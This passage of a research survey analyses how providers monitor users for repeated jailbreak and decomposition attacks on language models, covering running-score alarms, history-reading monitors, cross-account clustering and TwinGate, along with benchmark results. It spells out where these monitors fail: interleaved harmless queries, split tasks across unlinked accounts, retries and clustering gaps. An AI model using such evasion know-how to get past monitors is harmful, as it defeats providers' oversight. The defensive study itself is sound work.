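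*JBShield* (2025) tested whether a text encoder could separate harmful from harmless prompts by comparing each prompt's embedding with the average embeddings of known harmful and known harmless prompts. This approach averaged an F1 score of 0.62 across five models and nine attacks. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. JBShield's own method, which examines the concepts that a prompt activates inside the model, scored 0.94. The result suggests that a provider shouldn't rely on similarity of meaning to decide whether a request is harmful. Because the test judged each prompt on its own, it doesn't show how well a monitor could recognise repeated attempts.

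#### Retries and templates

Harmless text queries may resemble each other even more often than harmless image queries do. People resend a request after an error, rephrase it when the answer isn't what they wanted, or ask for the same paragraph in five different styles. Companies often put each customer's question into a fixed template. If the template is 500 words long and the question is 20, two unrelated requests share about 96% of their text, and a rule like Blacklight's would flag nearly all of the company's traffic. The film frames that Blacklight and GWAD wrongly flagged are probably a better guide to harmless text queries than the collections of unrelated photographs.

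A provider could reduce the problem by removing the template before comparing requests. It could also adapt Lee and colleagues' second check to use the scores that a safety classifier gives to successive requests or replies. The check may be able to detect drift in PAIR's scores, because each request builds on the last reply, but it would find little in Best-of-N's scores. It might also mistake a frustrated user for an attacker, because frustrated users also rewrite requests in response to the replies.

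#### Is there time to compare?

Even a monitor that measures similarity perfectly needs earlier queries to compare with. The table below shows the chance that the fast, moderate and slow attacks from the previous section succeed before each monitor described here can raise its first flag. The figures favour the defender because they assume that the monitor recognises every attack query as similar, flags as early as its design allows and blocks the flagged query.

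| Type of monitor | Earliest flag | Fast attack | Moderate attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Query 2 | 68% | 5% | 0.0002% |
| Lee and colleagues | Query 15 | Over 99.9% | 51% | 0.002% |
| Chen and colleagues, k = 50 | Query 51 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 0.008% |
| GWAD, with a full history | Query 258 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.04% |

All four types of monitor have plenty of time to catch the slow attack, but none can reliably stop the fast one. Only a monitor that reacts to the first match is likely to flag the moderate attack in time, and it would also flag a harmless user's first retry. A single match is therefore weak evidence, which might justify checking the request more closely but not closing the account.

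## Judging one account or conversation over time

A monitor that looks for similar queries is of little use against an attacker who keeps changing the subject or the wording. Each query may still produce weak evidence of an attack, such as a refusal or an unusually high classifier score. A monitor can add up this evidence across an account or a single conversation. Several such signs from the same account in one afternoon are stronger evidence than the same number spread over a year.

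### From counting flags to a running score

The simplest method is to count flags and raise an alarm at the m-th flag, as in the earlier model comparing alarms with successful attacks. This ignores unflagged queries, so five flags in ten queries have the same effect as five in 10,000.

A sequential likelihood-ratio test uses the unflagged queries as well. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s. After each query, the monitor compares how likely the result would be from an attacker with how likely it would be from a harmless user, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless queries and 50% of attack queries. A flag then changes the score by

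ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ +6.2,

and an unflagged query changes it by

ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ −0.7.

A score of 6.2 means that the evidence is 500 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless user. That isn't enough to act on, because attackers are rare. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, an account whose first query is flagged has only about a 5% chance of belonging to one. After two flags in a row, the chance is about 96%.

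The alarm level depends on which errors the provider will accept. In Wald's test, it is approximately ln((1 − β)/α), where β is the share of attackers the test may miss and α the share of harmless users it may wrongly accuse. With β = 10% and α = 1 in 10,000, the level is ln(9,000), or 9.1. One flag is therefore not enough for an alarm, but two close together are:

| Query | Flag | Change | Score |
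|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.7 | 0 (held at zero) |
| 2 | Yes | +6.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | No | −0.7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | No | −0.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | Yes | +6.2 | 11.0, alarm |

The test in the first row differs from Wald's original, which also clears the user and stops if the score falls to a lower limit. With these error rates, four unflagged queries in a row would clear a new account, and an attacker could begin with the fifth. A monitor therefore has to keep running, but it also has to hold the score at zero or above. Otherwise, 1,000 unflagged queries would bring the score to about −692, and an attacker who took over the account could trigger 112 flags in a row without an alarm. Statisticians call this version a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test.

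### What harmless queries do to the score

Each unflagged query between two flags makes the first flag count for less. The second flag raises the alarm only if no more than four unflagged queries come between them, and after nine unflagged queries the score is back at zero. This protects a developer who draws an occasional flag, but it also helps an attacker whose flags are far apart.

The table below compares the running score with two plain counts. The attacker is the moderate one from the earlier model, whose queries each have a 5% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of being flagged. Each query from the harmless user has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, independent of the others.

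| Alarm rule | Attacker succeeds first | False alarm within 1,000 harmless queries | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second flag, however old | 17% | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| Fifth flag, however old | 38% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Running score of 9.1 | 17% | 0.5% | 5% |

The running score stops this attacker as often as the two-flag count does, but raises about as few false alarms over 1,000 queries as the five-flag count. Wald's limit of 1 in 10,000 no longer applies, because the monitor keeps restarting from zero. The provider can expect about one false alarm per 200,000 harmless queries. The score does little against the fast attack, which succeeds before a second flag about 91% of the time if the classifier flags 30% of its queries.

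These results depend on the assumed flag rates. If the classifier flags only 10% of the moderate attacker's queries, the attacker succeeds first 64% of the time. At that rate, the increases from flagged queries and the decreases from unflagged ones almost exactly cancel out, so the score no longer tends to rise. The same happens if the classifier flags half of the attack queries but the attacker sends four harmless queries for each attack query.

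The assumption that flags are independent matters even more for harmless users. Someone whose innocent question is flagged will often reword it and try again. If the query after a flag has a 30% chance of being flagged too, the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 queries rises from 0.5% to about 26%. A provider could count flags on near-copies of one question as one flag, but that would also discount an attacker's rewording. A better approach would be to measure how often flags cluster in real harmless accounts and set the alarm level accordingly.

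If the classifier gives a number from 0 to 1 instead of just a flag, the monitor can calculate a separate ratio for each range of numbers, so that a 0.95 raises the score more than a 0.55. A language model can also estimate the risk from the conversation itself. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the probability of malicious intent at every turn, using the earlier turns as context. In its demonstration, one conversation moves from general political comment to a clearly malicious request over three turns, and the estimate rises as it should. A single example can't show how often the estimate would also rise in an ordinary political argument.

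### When every query looks harmless

A running score works only if its classifier rates attack queries as at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones. Decomposition attacks are designed to remove this difference. The attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that ordinary people also ask, gets the answers and combines them elsewhere. The target model may never give an answer that is harmful by itself.

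Such attacks occur in practice. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud reported by OpenAI, in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked for help with cover letters and interview questions. Each request resembled one from an honest applicant.

The attacks can also be short. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, started with 491 invented programming tasks that two commercial models refused when asked directly. For 262 of them, a small model run by the researchers could split the task into requests that the protected service answered, then assemble a working result. The 91 tasks in their main test needed two to six requests each, with an average of four. An account monitor may therefore have to recognise the purpose of an attack from three ordinary-looking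 queries.

#### A test built for account monitors

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to test both the attacks and the monitors. Ordinary jailbreak tests don't suit this purpose. If an attacker's own unrestricted model can answer a question, the protected model adds nothing, and if the protected model answers it directly, there is nothing to detect. They measure what the attacker gains as

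Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of questions in the set T that the attack answers correctly with the protected model's help, and r_weak is the share that the attacker's weaker model answers correctly alone.

To find suitable questions, they asked GPT-4.1 to turn multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of dangerous knowledge, into more harmful ones. They then applied three filters:

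1. Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have stronger safety training, had to refuse the question.
3. Two weaker models had to answer it wrongly in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The main text gives 4,800 candidates, but the rounds described in an appendix add up to 7,500. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the attacks gained less. The researchers relied on agreement among models instead of having experts check the answers, so some answers counted as correct may be wrong.

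The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. Each attack could call the protected model twelve times per question. PAIR split its calls into six parallel searches of two attempts each, which gave it little chance to adjust to refusals. Adversarial Reasoning is another automated search, and the last column shows results for the researchers' own improved form of decomposition.

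| Target | Direct question | PAIR | Crescendo | Adversarial Reasoning | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 62.7 | 52.7 | 65.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Decomposition had a large advantage only against GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did worse than all three jailbreaks in the table. This makes sense because an attacker gains little by hiding a question that the model would answer anyway.

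Random guessing would get 25% of the four-option questions right, and refusals count as wrong answers, so PAIR can score below 25%. Against GPT-5, decomposition beat guessing by about 20 to 26 percentage points. An attacker who starts with a better model can gain nothing from GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered 73% of the questions correctly both with and without it.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the attack's partial questions. If it refused the others, an attack of twelve queries would leave about six refusals in the log, enough for a monitor that counts refusals as well as flags to detect it. That could change if newer models answer more of the partial questions, or if attackers learn to write more innocent-looking ones.

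#### Remembering the worst queries

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tested how well a classifier could judge single prompts, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposition prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76, so decomposition prompts were still harder to detect.

They then tested monitors that judge users rather than single prompts. A simple monitor that checks a user's most recent queries together worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries crowded out the harmful ones. Their improved monitor keeps the 30 queries that the trained classifier rated most harmful, however old they are. A language model checks this list with each new query. If the model flags the user as an attacker, the provider denies further requests.

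The benefit depended on which model read the list. With the trained Llama Guard, AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger model that was better at finding patterns across prompts, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

The number of innocent users this monitor would flag is less clear. An appendix reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, at settings that catch 90% of attackers. The user monitor's precision was between 13% and 19%, or roughly four to seven false flags for every correct one. The column labelled as the false positive rate is 100% minus precision, so it doesn't give the share of innocent users flagged.

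The appendix also compares the user monitor with judging prompts one at a time, which had a precision of 16% when one in ten queries was harmful and 0.3% when one in 1,000 was. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the monitor's precision appears to be calculated per user and the other method's per prompt. Precision per prompt falls when harmful prompts are rarer, even if the classifier performs just as well. The results for the lowest rate, one harmful query in 4,000, are also puzzling, because most simulated attackers would not have sent a single harmful query within the 400-query maximum described in the main text.

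Unlike a running score, a list of a user's worst queries keeps the evidence when harmless queries come in between, but a heavy user's list looks more suspicious over time simply because there are more queries to choose from. If the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless queries, a developer who sends 30,000 harmless queries will have about 30 flags, enough to fill the list. The input to the model that reads the list should therefore include the total number of queries the user has sent.

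Each simulated user in the test had between 10 and 400 earlier queries and received one verdict. The test didn't measure whether that verdict would have come before the attacker had all the necessary pieces. An attack that needs four queries could be over before the history is long enough to interpret.

### Reading the conversation turn by turn

Some monitors check after each message whether the requests so far, taken together, serve a harmful goal. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested these sequential monitors on decomposition attacks, using DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks split into steps. They counted a monitor as successful if it flagged the conversation at or before the step that made the harmful goal achievable.

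Pramod and colleagues later ran these monitors and several others on longer transcripts built from the same tasks. They also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In the results below, one small open model, Gemma 4, acted as every monitor, and each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
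|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Judges the purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| Judges the latest action in the light of the conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then judges them | 93% | 50% |
| 2025 monitor, immediate verdict | 94% | 14% |
| 2025 monitor, step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 26% |

Reading the history increased the share of attacks flagged by about 15 to 18 percentage points. The timing results were poor, but nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. An early flag still stops the attack, so the last column understates how well these monitors did for a provider that mainly wants to act before the first harmful answer. But they often flagged preparatory steps that were not harmful themselves. In one of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, nothing harmful had happened.

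A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for closing accounts, though it might be acceptable for triggering a second check that the user doesn't notice. The rates may be worse in real use, since Gemma 4 also wrote the agent's messages and the tool output in every transcript.

The monitors had particular trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refused at its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as errors because no harm followed. A provider looking for repeated jailbreak attempts might not, since a refused request is still evidence about the user. The provider therefore has to decide whether the monitor is judging the agent's conduct or the user's intentions.

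Even a monitor given exactly the right requests may fail to detect that together they are enough to complete a forbidden task. Sun and colleagues asked a language model directly whether a small set of requests was sufficient for such a task. The model scored 0.758 on the same scale as AUC, and catching every sufficient set meant wrongly flagging 48.3% of the insufficient ones.

#### Before or after the reply

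A turn-by-turn monitor can judge a reply before or after the user sees it. *THRD* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. One part reads the conversation in order and labels it safe or unsafe. Another checks each reply for harmful or sensitive content after the system has sent it, and the result affects the decision at the next turn. The reasoning is that a single reply in a gradual attack seldom does all the harm. But this check can't stop the user from seeing a reply that supplies the last missing piece.

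TurnGate, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *One Turn Too Late*, examines the proposed reply before the user receives it. It tries to find the earliest turn at which the reply would give the user enough information to do something harmful. This is stricter than asking whether the conversation looks suspicious, because a curious user may explore a sensitive subject for several turns without reaching that point. According to the paper, the training and test data include harmless conversations chosen to resemble the attacks, and the first dangerous turn is marked in each attack.

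Like any check on replies, this one has to delay the answer or risk showing part of it before the check finishes. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads only requests can often finish before the model starts writing.

Short conversations give a detector less evidence. *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026) tested a detector on only the first three turns of five-turn conversations. The detector caught 80% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged 11% of the controls. When the researchers also reworded the conversations, which should have made the task harder, the detector caught 86% of the deceptive ones and flagged none of the controls. The test set may be too small for these differences to be meaningful.

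#### Long histories

Some classifiers can't read a long conversation in full. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combined small classifiers that accept only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it cut longer conversations to fit. Its best F1 score on whole conversations was 0.70. The alternative is to score each turn separately and flag the conversation if any turn looks malicious, but false flags then accumulate over a long conversation, as they do over a long account history.

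Larger models can read more text but don't necessarily judge it well. *Paranoid Monitors* artificially lengthened records of AI agents carrying out a bank transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. An alarm level that works on short histories could therefore flag the wrong users on long ones. The paper proposes that the monitor first keep a neutral record of what has happened, called a ledger, and then judge the ledger against the rules. This restored the difference in scores between harmless and malicious runs, but the evidence comes from variations on a single agent task, not from the histories of real accounts.

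A summary also reduces the cost. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after every message, a conversation of n equally long messages makes it read

n(n + 1)/2

messages in total. For 70 messages, that is 2,485, compared with 70 if it reads each one once. Pramod and colleagues also averaged five verdicts per judgment from the models they ran themselves, which multiplies the number of verdicts by five. Providers can avoid much of the rereading by storing intermediate calculations. The list of worst queries has a fixed limit, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume about 1,000 tokens per query, so a full list still holds 30,000 tokens. They consider this relatively inexpensive because it takes one extra model call and the list seldom changes.

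A running score takes almost no extra compute once the classifier has evaluated each query. A provider could calculate it for every account and use a language model to read the history only when the score begins to rise. This would save money but could miss decomposition attacks, whose queries may never raise the score.

### A defence that learns during the attack

Besides informing the decision to raise an alarm, query history can change how the system responds to the next query. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) place a small language model in front of the target model to rewrite every incoming request. The target model then answers the rewritten version.

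The rewriter first learns to turn known jailbreak prompts back into the plain harmful requests behind them, which the target model is more likely to refuse. Further training rewards the rewriter when the target model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. Both stages happen before deployment.

The rewriter then keeps training on the queries it receives. If the target's reply contains any of 208 standard refusal phrases, the system treats the request as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make a refusal more likely next time. So when an attacker slightly rewords a refused request, the rewriter has already been trained on a similar one. In the experiments, the rewriter updated after every five queries.

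Learning from a run of nearly identical prompts could make the rewriter too specialised. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update g into a part g∥ that points in the same direction as recent updates and a part g⊥ that is new. The system applies

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥,

with λ = 0.01, so it keeps the new part and almost removes the repeated one. It also goes back over some of the original training examples so that it doesn't forget how to handle ordinary requests.

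The test mixed harmful and harmless requests in random order. Against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts over many attempts, GPT-4o mini's replies had a Llama Guard harmfulness score of 0.67 without a defence, 0.40 with the rewriter alone, and 0.23 with updates during use. Learning during use therefore accounted for about two fifths of the improvement. With SmoothLLM, the defence that compares replies to altered copies of a request, the score was 0.56. Kaneko and colleagues also report better answers to harmless requests, probably because the rewriter makes unclear questions clearer.

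The rewriter learned from the whole stream of requests rather than from one account, so an attacker's failures would strengthen the defence against other attackers and against the same person on a new account. But wrongly refusing a harmless question would train the rewriter to make the same mistake more likely for everyone. A provider could limit this damage by keeping a separate version of the rewriter for each suspicious account, but would then lose the shared protection.

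Attacks that succeed in one or two queries would usually end before the next update. PAIR's twenty queries would allow time for about four updates. For attacks of that length, a defence that learns also gives an account monitor more time to detect the attack. Suppose the updates reduced the moderate attacker's chance of success per query from 5% to about 2.9%, in proportion to the drop in the AutoDAN score, and left the flag rate at 50%. The chance of success before the running score raised its alarm would then fall from 17% to about 11%.

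## Linking related requests across accounts

A monitor that tracks each account separately starts from zero when the attacker opens a new one. In the earlier model, the moderate attacker, who needs 20 queries on average, succeeds before the fifth flag 38% of the time. With five accounts that the provider treats as different people, the same attacker succeeds 91% of the time. If the provider can link the accounts and add up their flags, the success rate returns to 38%.

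Attackers do divide their work in this way. Brown and colleagues cite an operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against thirty targets. A separate program split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic later reconstructed the operation from evidence in separate sessions.

A provider can sometimes link two accounts through account details, timing and network routing. Otherwise, it can rely only on the content of the requests.

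### Scoring, clustering and review

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 links requests by content while an attack is still running. It handles each new request in six steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads one conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model, like the text encoders described earlier, turns the request and its context into a position.
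3. The monitor compares this position with the centres of its clusters, which hold earlier requests from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score. It drops exact duplicates and sorts the rest by suspicion.
5. The monitor decides whether to call a second language model, the reviewer. It does so if the new request scores high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the cluster has collected enough evidence. That means that at least k earlier entries exceed a minimum score and the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold.
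6. The reviewer reads the new request beside the most suspicious earlier entries and allows or refuses it.

In the invented log of ten queries, linking requests across accounts could raise the alarm at query 7, three queries before the harmful answer. Suppose that k is 3, the minimum score is 0.4 and the threshold is 2.0. If all ten requests fall into one cluster, account A's first three scores add up to 2.52, which triggers a review. Query 7 comes from account B, which has no history, and its score of 0.47 is too low for a flag. But the reviewer sees it next to three entries from account A that scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88.

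Whether the evidence rule triggers depends on the clustering. In query 4, the attacker moved the question to a new setting. If that put the later requests in a separate cluster, that cluster's three highest scores would total only 1.81 and the rule would never trigger. The final version of the monitor therefore checks several related clusters for each request, not just the nearest.

Dropping exact duplicates also makes some jailbreak attacks harder to detect. An attacker who sends the same request 100 times, hoping the model will comply once, leaves only one entry in the cluster. A provider should therefore also count identical requests, which would reveal this attack.

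### Why most users notice no delay

Brown and colleagues considered regrouping all stored conversations whenever a request arrived, but the work grows with the square of their number. With 100,000 conversations, there are about five billion pairs. Searching for the nearest earlier conversations takes 100,000 comparisons. If those conversations form 1,000 clusters, comparing the request with the cluster centres takes only 1,000. The cost of a request is roughly

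C_score + (d × M + M log M) + q × C_review,

where C_score is the cost of the first score, M the number of clusters and d the length of the list of numbers that gives a position. The term M log M covers sorting the clusters by closeness. C_review is the cost of the reviewer, and q is 1 if the monitor calls it and 0 if it doesn't.

For about 99% of requests, q is 0 and the delay stays close to that of the standard monitor. The remaining 1% wait for the reviewer. The comparison assumes that the provider already has a language model score every request. For a provider that uses only a light classifier, adding this scoring would be the expensive step.

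### How many attacks it caught, and how soon

For the main test, Brown and colleagues mixed attack conversations into harmless ones from programming agents and web chats. In each attack, a weaker model split a hacking exercise among agents running GPT-5.2, and the monitor received only the agents' conversations. The weaker model solved none of the ten hardest exercises alone but solved 37% with this disguised help. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations that contained a refusal.

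| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | About 85% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor did better at every setting, but more background traffic made attacks harder to detect. To catch about 85% of attacks, it had to refuse roughly 3% of harmless conversations in the smaller mix and 4.3% in the larger one. Brown and colleagues say its advantage narrows as background traffic grows very large.

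Its false alarms would make it hard to justify closing accounts. One of the larger mixes contained 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongly refused conversations, more than the number of attack conversations. Attacks are probably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred at a real provider, so an even larger share of refusals would be mistaken. The policy in the test also forbade hacking exercises that many providers would allow, and an older small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made all the judgments.

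The claim that the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier comes from a comparison at the larger mix. The cross-account monitor let through 25.4 harmful steps before detection at a setting that caught 85.0% of attacks, while the standard monitor let through 37.2 at a setting that caught 68.3%. Neither figure describes a typical attack. The paper labels them TTD99, which suggests the 99th percentile, and it counts a missed attack as if it had been detected at its last step. Since both monitors missed far more than 1% of attacks, the figures probably describe missed attacks. They support the conclusion that the cross-account monitor lets through fewer harmful steps overall, but they don't show how likely it is to detect an attack before the first harmful step.

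### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They knew how the monitor worked, could see its scores and cluster assignments, and could clear its memory, which gave them better conditions than an outside attacker would have.

The testers found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster long enough to cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but they don't claim to have solved the problem, since a determined attacker can hide some of the evidence.

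The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. This was true both of split tasks and of ordinary jailbreaks that presented a harmful request as routine programming work. Within a single conversation, a longer history helped only up to a point. The flagging rate was higher for conversations of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens than for those under 2,000, but it did not rise further in longer ones.

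Part of that difference arises because the monitor's reviewer is instructed to treat repetition across sessions as strong evidence and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. A reviewer with other instructions might make more use of a long conversation. The testers also left an unusually large number of attacks to link, more than 85 per user name on average, whereas several of the attacks described earlier need about ten queries. Brown and colleagues give no false positive rate for jailbreaks specifically, and security engineers working on one project from several accounts could produce a similar build-up of related requests.

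### Linking requests without account data

Brown and colleagues' reviewer still sees which session each entry came from. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the provider has no trustworthy information about users, only a single stream of anonymous requests. Their monitor, also called TwinGate, is designed to recognise the parts of a split task by their shared purpose.

This is difficult because the parts may have little in common on the surface. Questions about wiring and about fertiliser, for example, can serve the same harmful aim without sharing a topic. Sun, Li and colleagues therefore trained an encoder on harmful tasks together with the parts into which other models had split them. For each harmful part i, training minimises

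L_i = −(1/|P|) × Σₚ log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)].

Here z is a request's position, P is the set of other requests that belong to the same harmful task, p runs over that set, and j runs over every other request in the training batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the encoder separates requests. The loss falls when requests from the same task move closer together and when all other requests move away. Harmless requests appear only among the requests indexed by j, so training pushes them away from harmful ones without pulling them together. Performance collapsed in a version that also pulled harmless requests together.

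TwinGate blocks a request if its position is close enough to any earlier request's. It can't block the first part of a task, because nothing related has arrived yet. On average, it first blocked an attacker at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test, requiring two matching earlier requests instead of one lowered the share of harmful tasks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

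The false positive rate is much lower than the cross-account monitor's, but the two aren't directly comparable because their units differ. If errors are independent, blocking 0.2% of requests affects about 2% of ten-request conversations.

TwinGate needs much less computing power than filters based on larger language models. Its two small encoders handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, while the filters managed about 200 on the same hardware. Memory is a tighter limit. One processor could hold about six million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, and an attacker could wait longer than that. Sun, Li and colleagues reduced the problem by merging similar old entries, and found that performance held up even when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic.

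Sun, Li and colleagues also tested TwinGate against an automated attack that revises its plan as it goes. The attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time with TwinGate. Attackers who adapted to the monitor, including one with a full copy of it, succeeded at most 18% of the time. Allowing more attempts didn't help any of them. They say each failed attempt stays in the store and makes the next one easier to recognise.

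#### Near-copies of a refused request

TwinGate may not do as well against a jailbreak search. To protect popular harmless questions, it uses a second encoder to find near-copies of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict. Many jailbreak searches consist largely of near-copies, so if TwinGate allowed the first request, it might allow the rest.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends the opposite, treating several near-duplicates of already denied requests as a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts. The two approaches are compatible if the monitor also records how the target model responded. It can then flag near-copies of refused questions for a closer look and treat near-copies of questions the model answered normally as probably harmless.

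#### Habits instead of topics

Sessions can also resemble each other in how the attacker works. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, compared sessions with different AI agents inside one organisation. Their similarity score gave a weight of 0.6 to the sequence of tools the agent used and what happened after errors, and 0.4 to small features of the writing, such as punctuation and word endings. They also measured timing but gave it no weight because it didn't improve the results.

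The score reached an AUC of 0.82 at distinguishing pairs of sessions by the same attacker from unrelated pairs. Scores from detectors that judge one session at a time did little better than chance. But 1,000 sessions form almost 500,000 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, so a method with this accuracy would produce many false links. The score could help an analyst decide which sessions to read together, but it is too weak to justify closing an account. The test used artificial attackers that could not see the scores and adjust to them.

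### When nothing links the accounts

In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied how well any monitor could do if the attacker's accounts can't be linked. Their result is far less encouraging than that of the earlier TwinGate paper, whose lead author was also Sun.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different part of a program. Each part is harmless, but together they make a tool that the provider forbids. The accounts might belong to a single attacker who joins the parts on a private computer, or to three programmers who have never met and each need one part for their own work. The provider's log is identical in both cases, so a monitor must make the same decisions in both. The meaning of the requests is already clear, so a better classifier doesn't help. The monitor would need to know who receives the answers, which the log doesn't record.

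The monitor can still refuse some requests, at a cost to harmless users. Suppose that for every attack, harmless users ask for part A 10 times, part B 20 times and part C 40 times. The attacker needs all three parts, so the cheapest way to stop the attack is to refuse every request for part A, which also turns away 10 harmless requests. If the provider accepts only B wrongful refusals per attack on average, it can apply this rule only some of the time, and the lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is

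1 − B/10.

With one wrongful refusal per attack, 90% of attacks succeed. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove the general version, which replaces the 10 with a sum over all forbidden tasks. Each task adds the number of harmless requests for its least requested part.

Account history can greatly reduce the share of harmless requests a monitor must refuse to stop attacks. If harmless users ask for part A from long-standing accounts and the attacker asks from a new one, the monitor can refuse only the new account. With the requests that Sun, Zhao and colleagues collected, an ideal monitor in this favourable situation could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same parts. When every harmless user also had a new account, it had to refuse 17.5%.

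#### What retries change

These results assume that the attacker asks for each part once. But a refused user can try again, perhaps in different words or from another account. If the monitor refuses requests for part A half the time at random, an attacker who makes five attempts gets it 97% of the time. To withhold part A, the monitor has to refuse every attempt, including those from harmless users, who also try again.

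Sun, Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect. Let β be the share of harmless requests for these parts that the provider is willing to refuse, d the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack at the first attempt, and R the number of attempts each user makes. The lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is

1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In one of their examples, d is about 5% and β is 1%. The attacker then succeeds 80% of the time with one attempt, 90% with two and 99% with sixteen. The monitor loses ground because each harmless user it turns away now accounts for sixteen refusals, so an allowance of 1% covers about a sixteenth as many users. Even in the favourable situation with long-standing accounts, the attacker's success rate rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

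If the provider counts harmless users who never get an answer, instead of refused requests, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. Some providers may prefer that measure, since a user who is refused sixteen times has lost only one answer.

Whatever the unit, retries also let the attacker learn from each reply which kinds of request get through, while the provider doesn't find out whether it refused an attacker or a harmless user. In simulations, attackers who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked their requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach. The simulations assumed that the service is in the same state for every attempt, which would not be true with a monitor that stores failed attempts, as TwinGate does.

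#### Testing ten policies

Sun, Zhao and colleagues compared actual monitors with the ideal one on the 91 programming tasks described earlier, which required 365 parts. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A monitor could refuse at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tested ten policies: eight monitors, a baseline with no defence, and one policy given an exact list of which part each request would supply.

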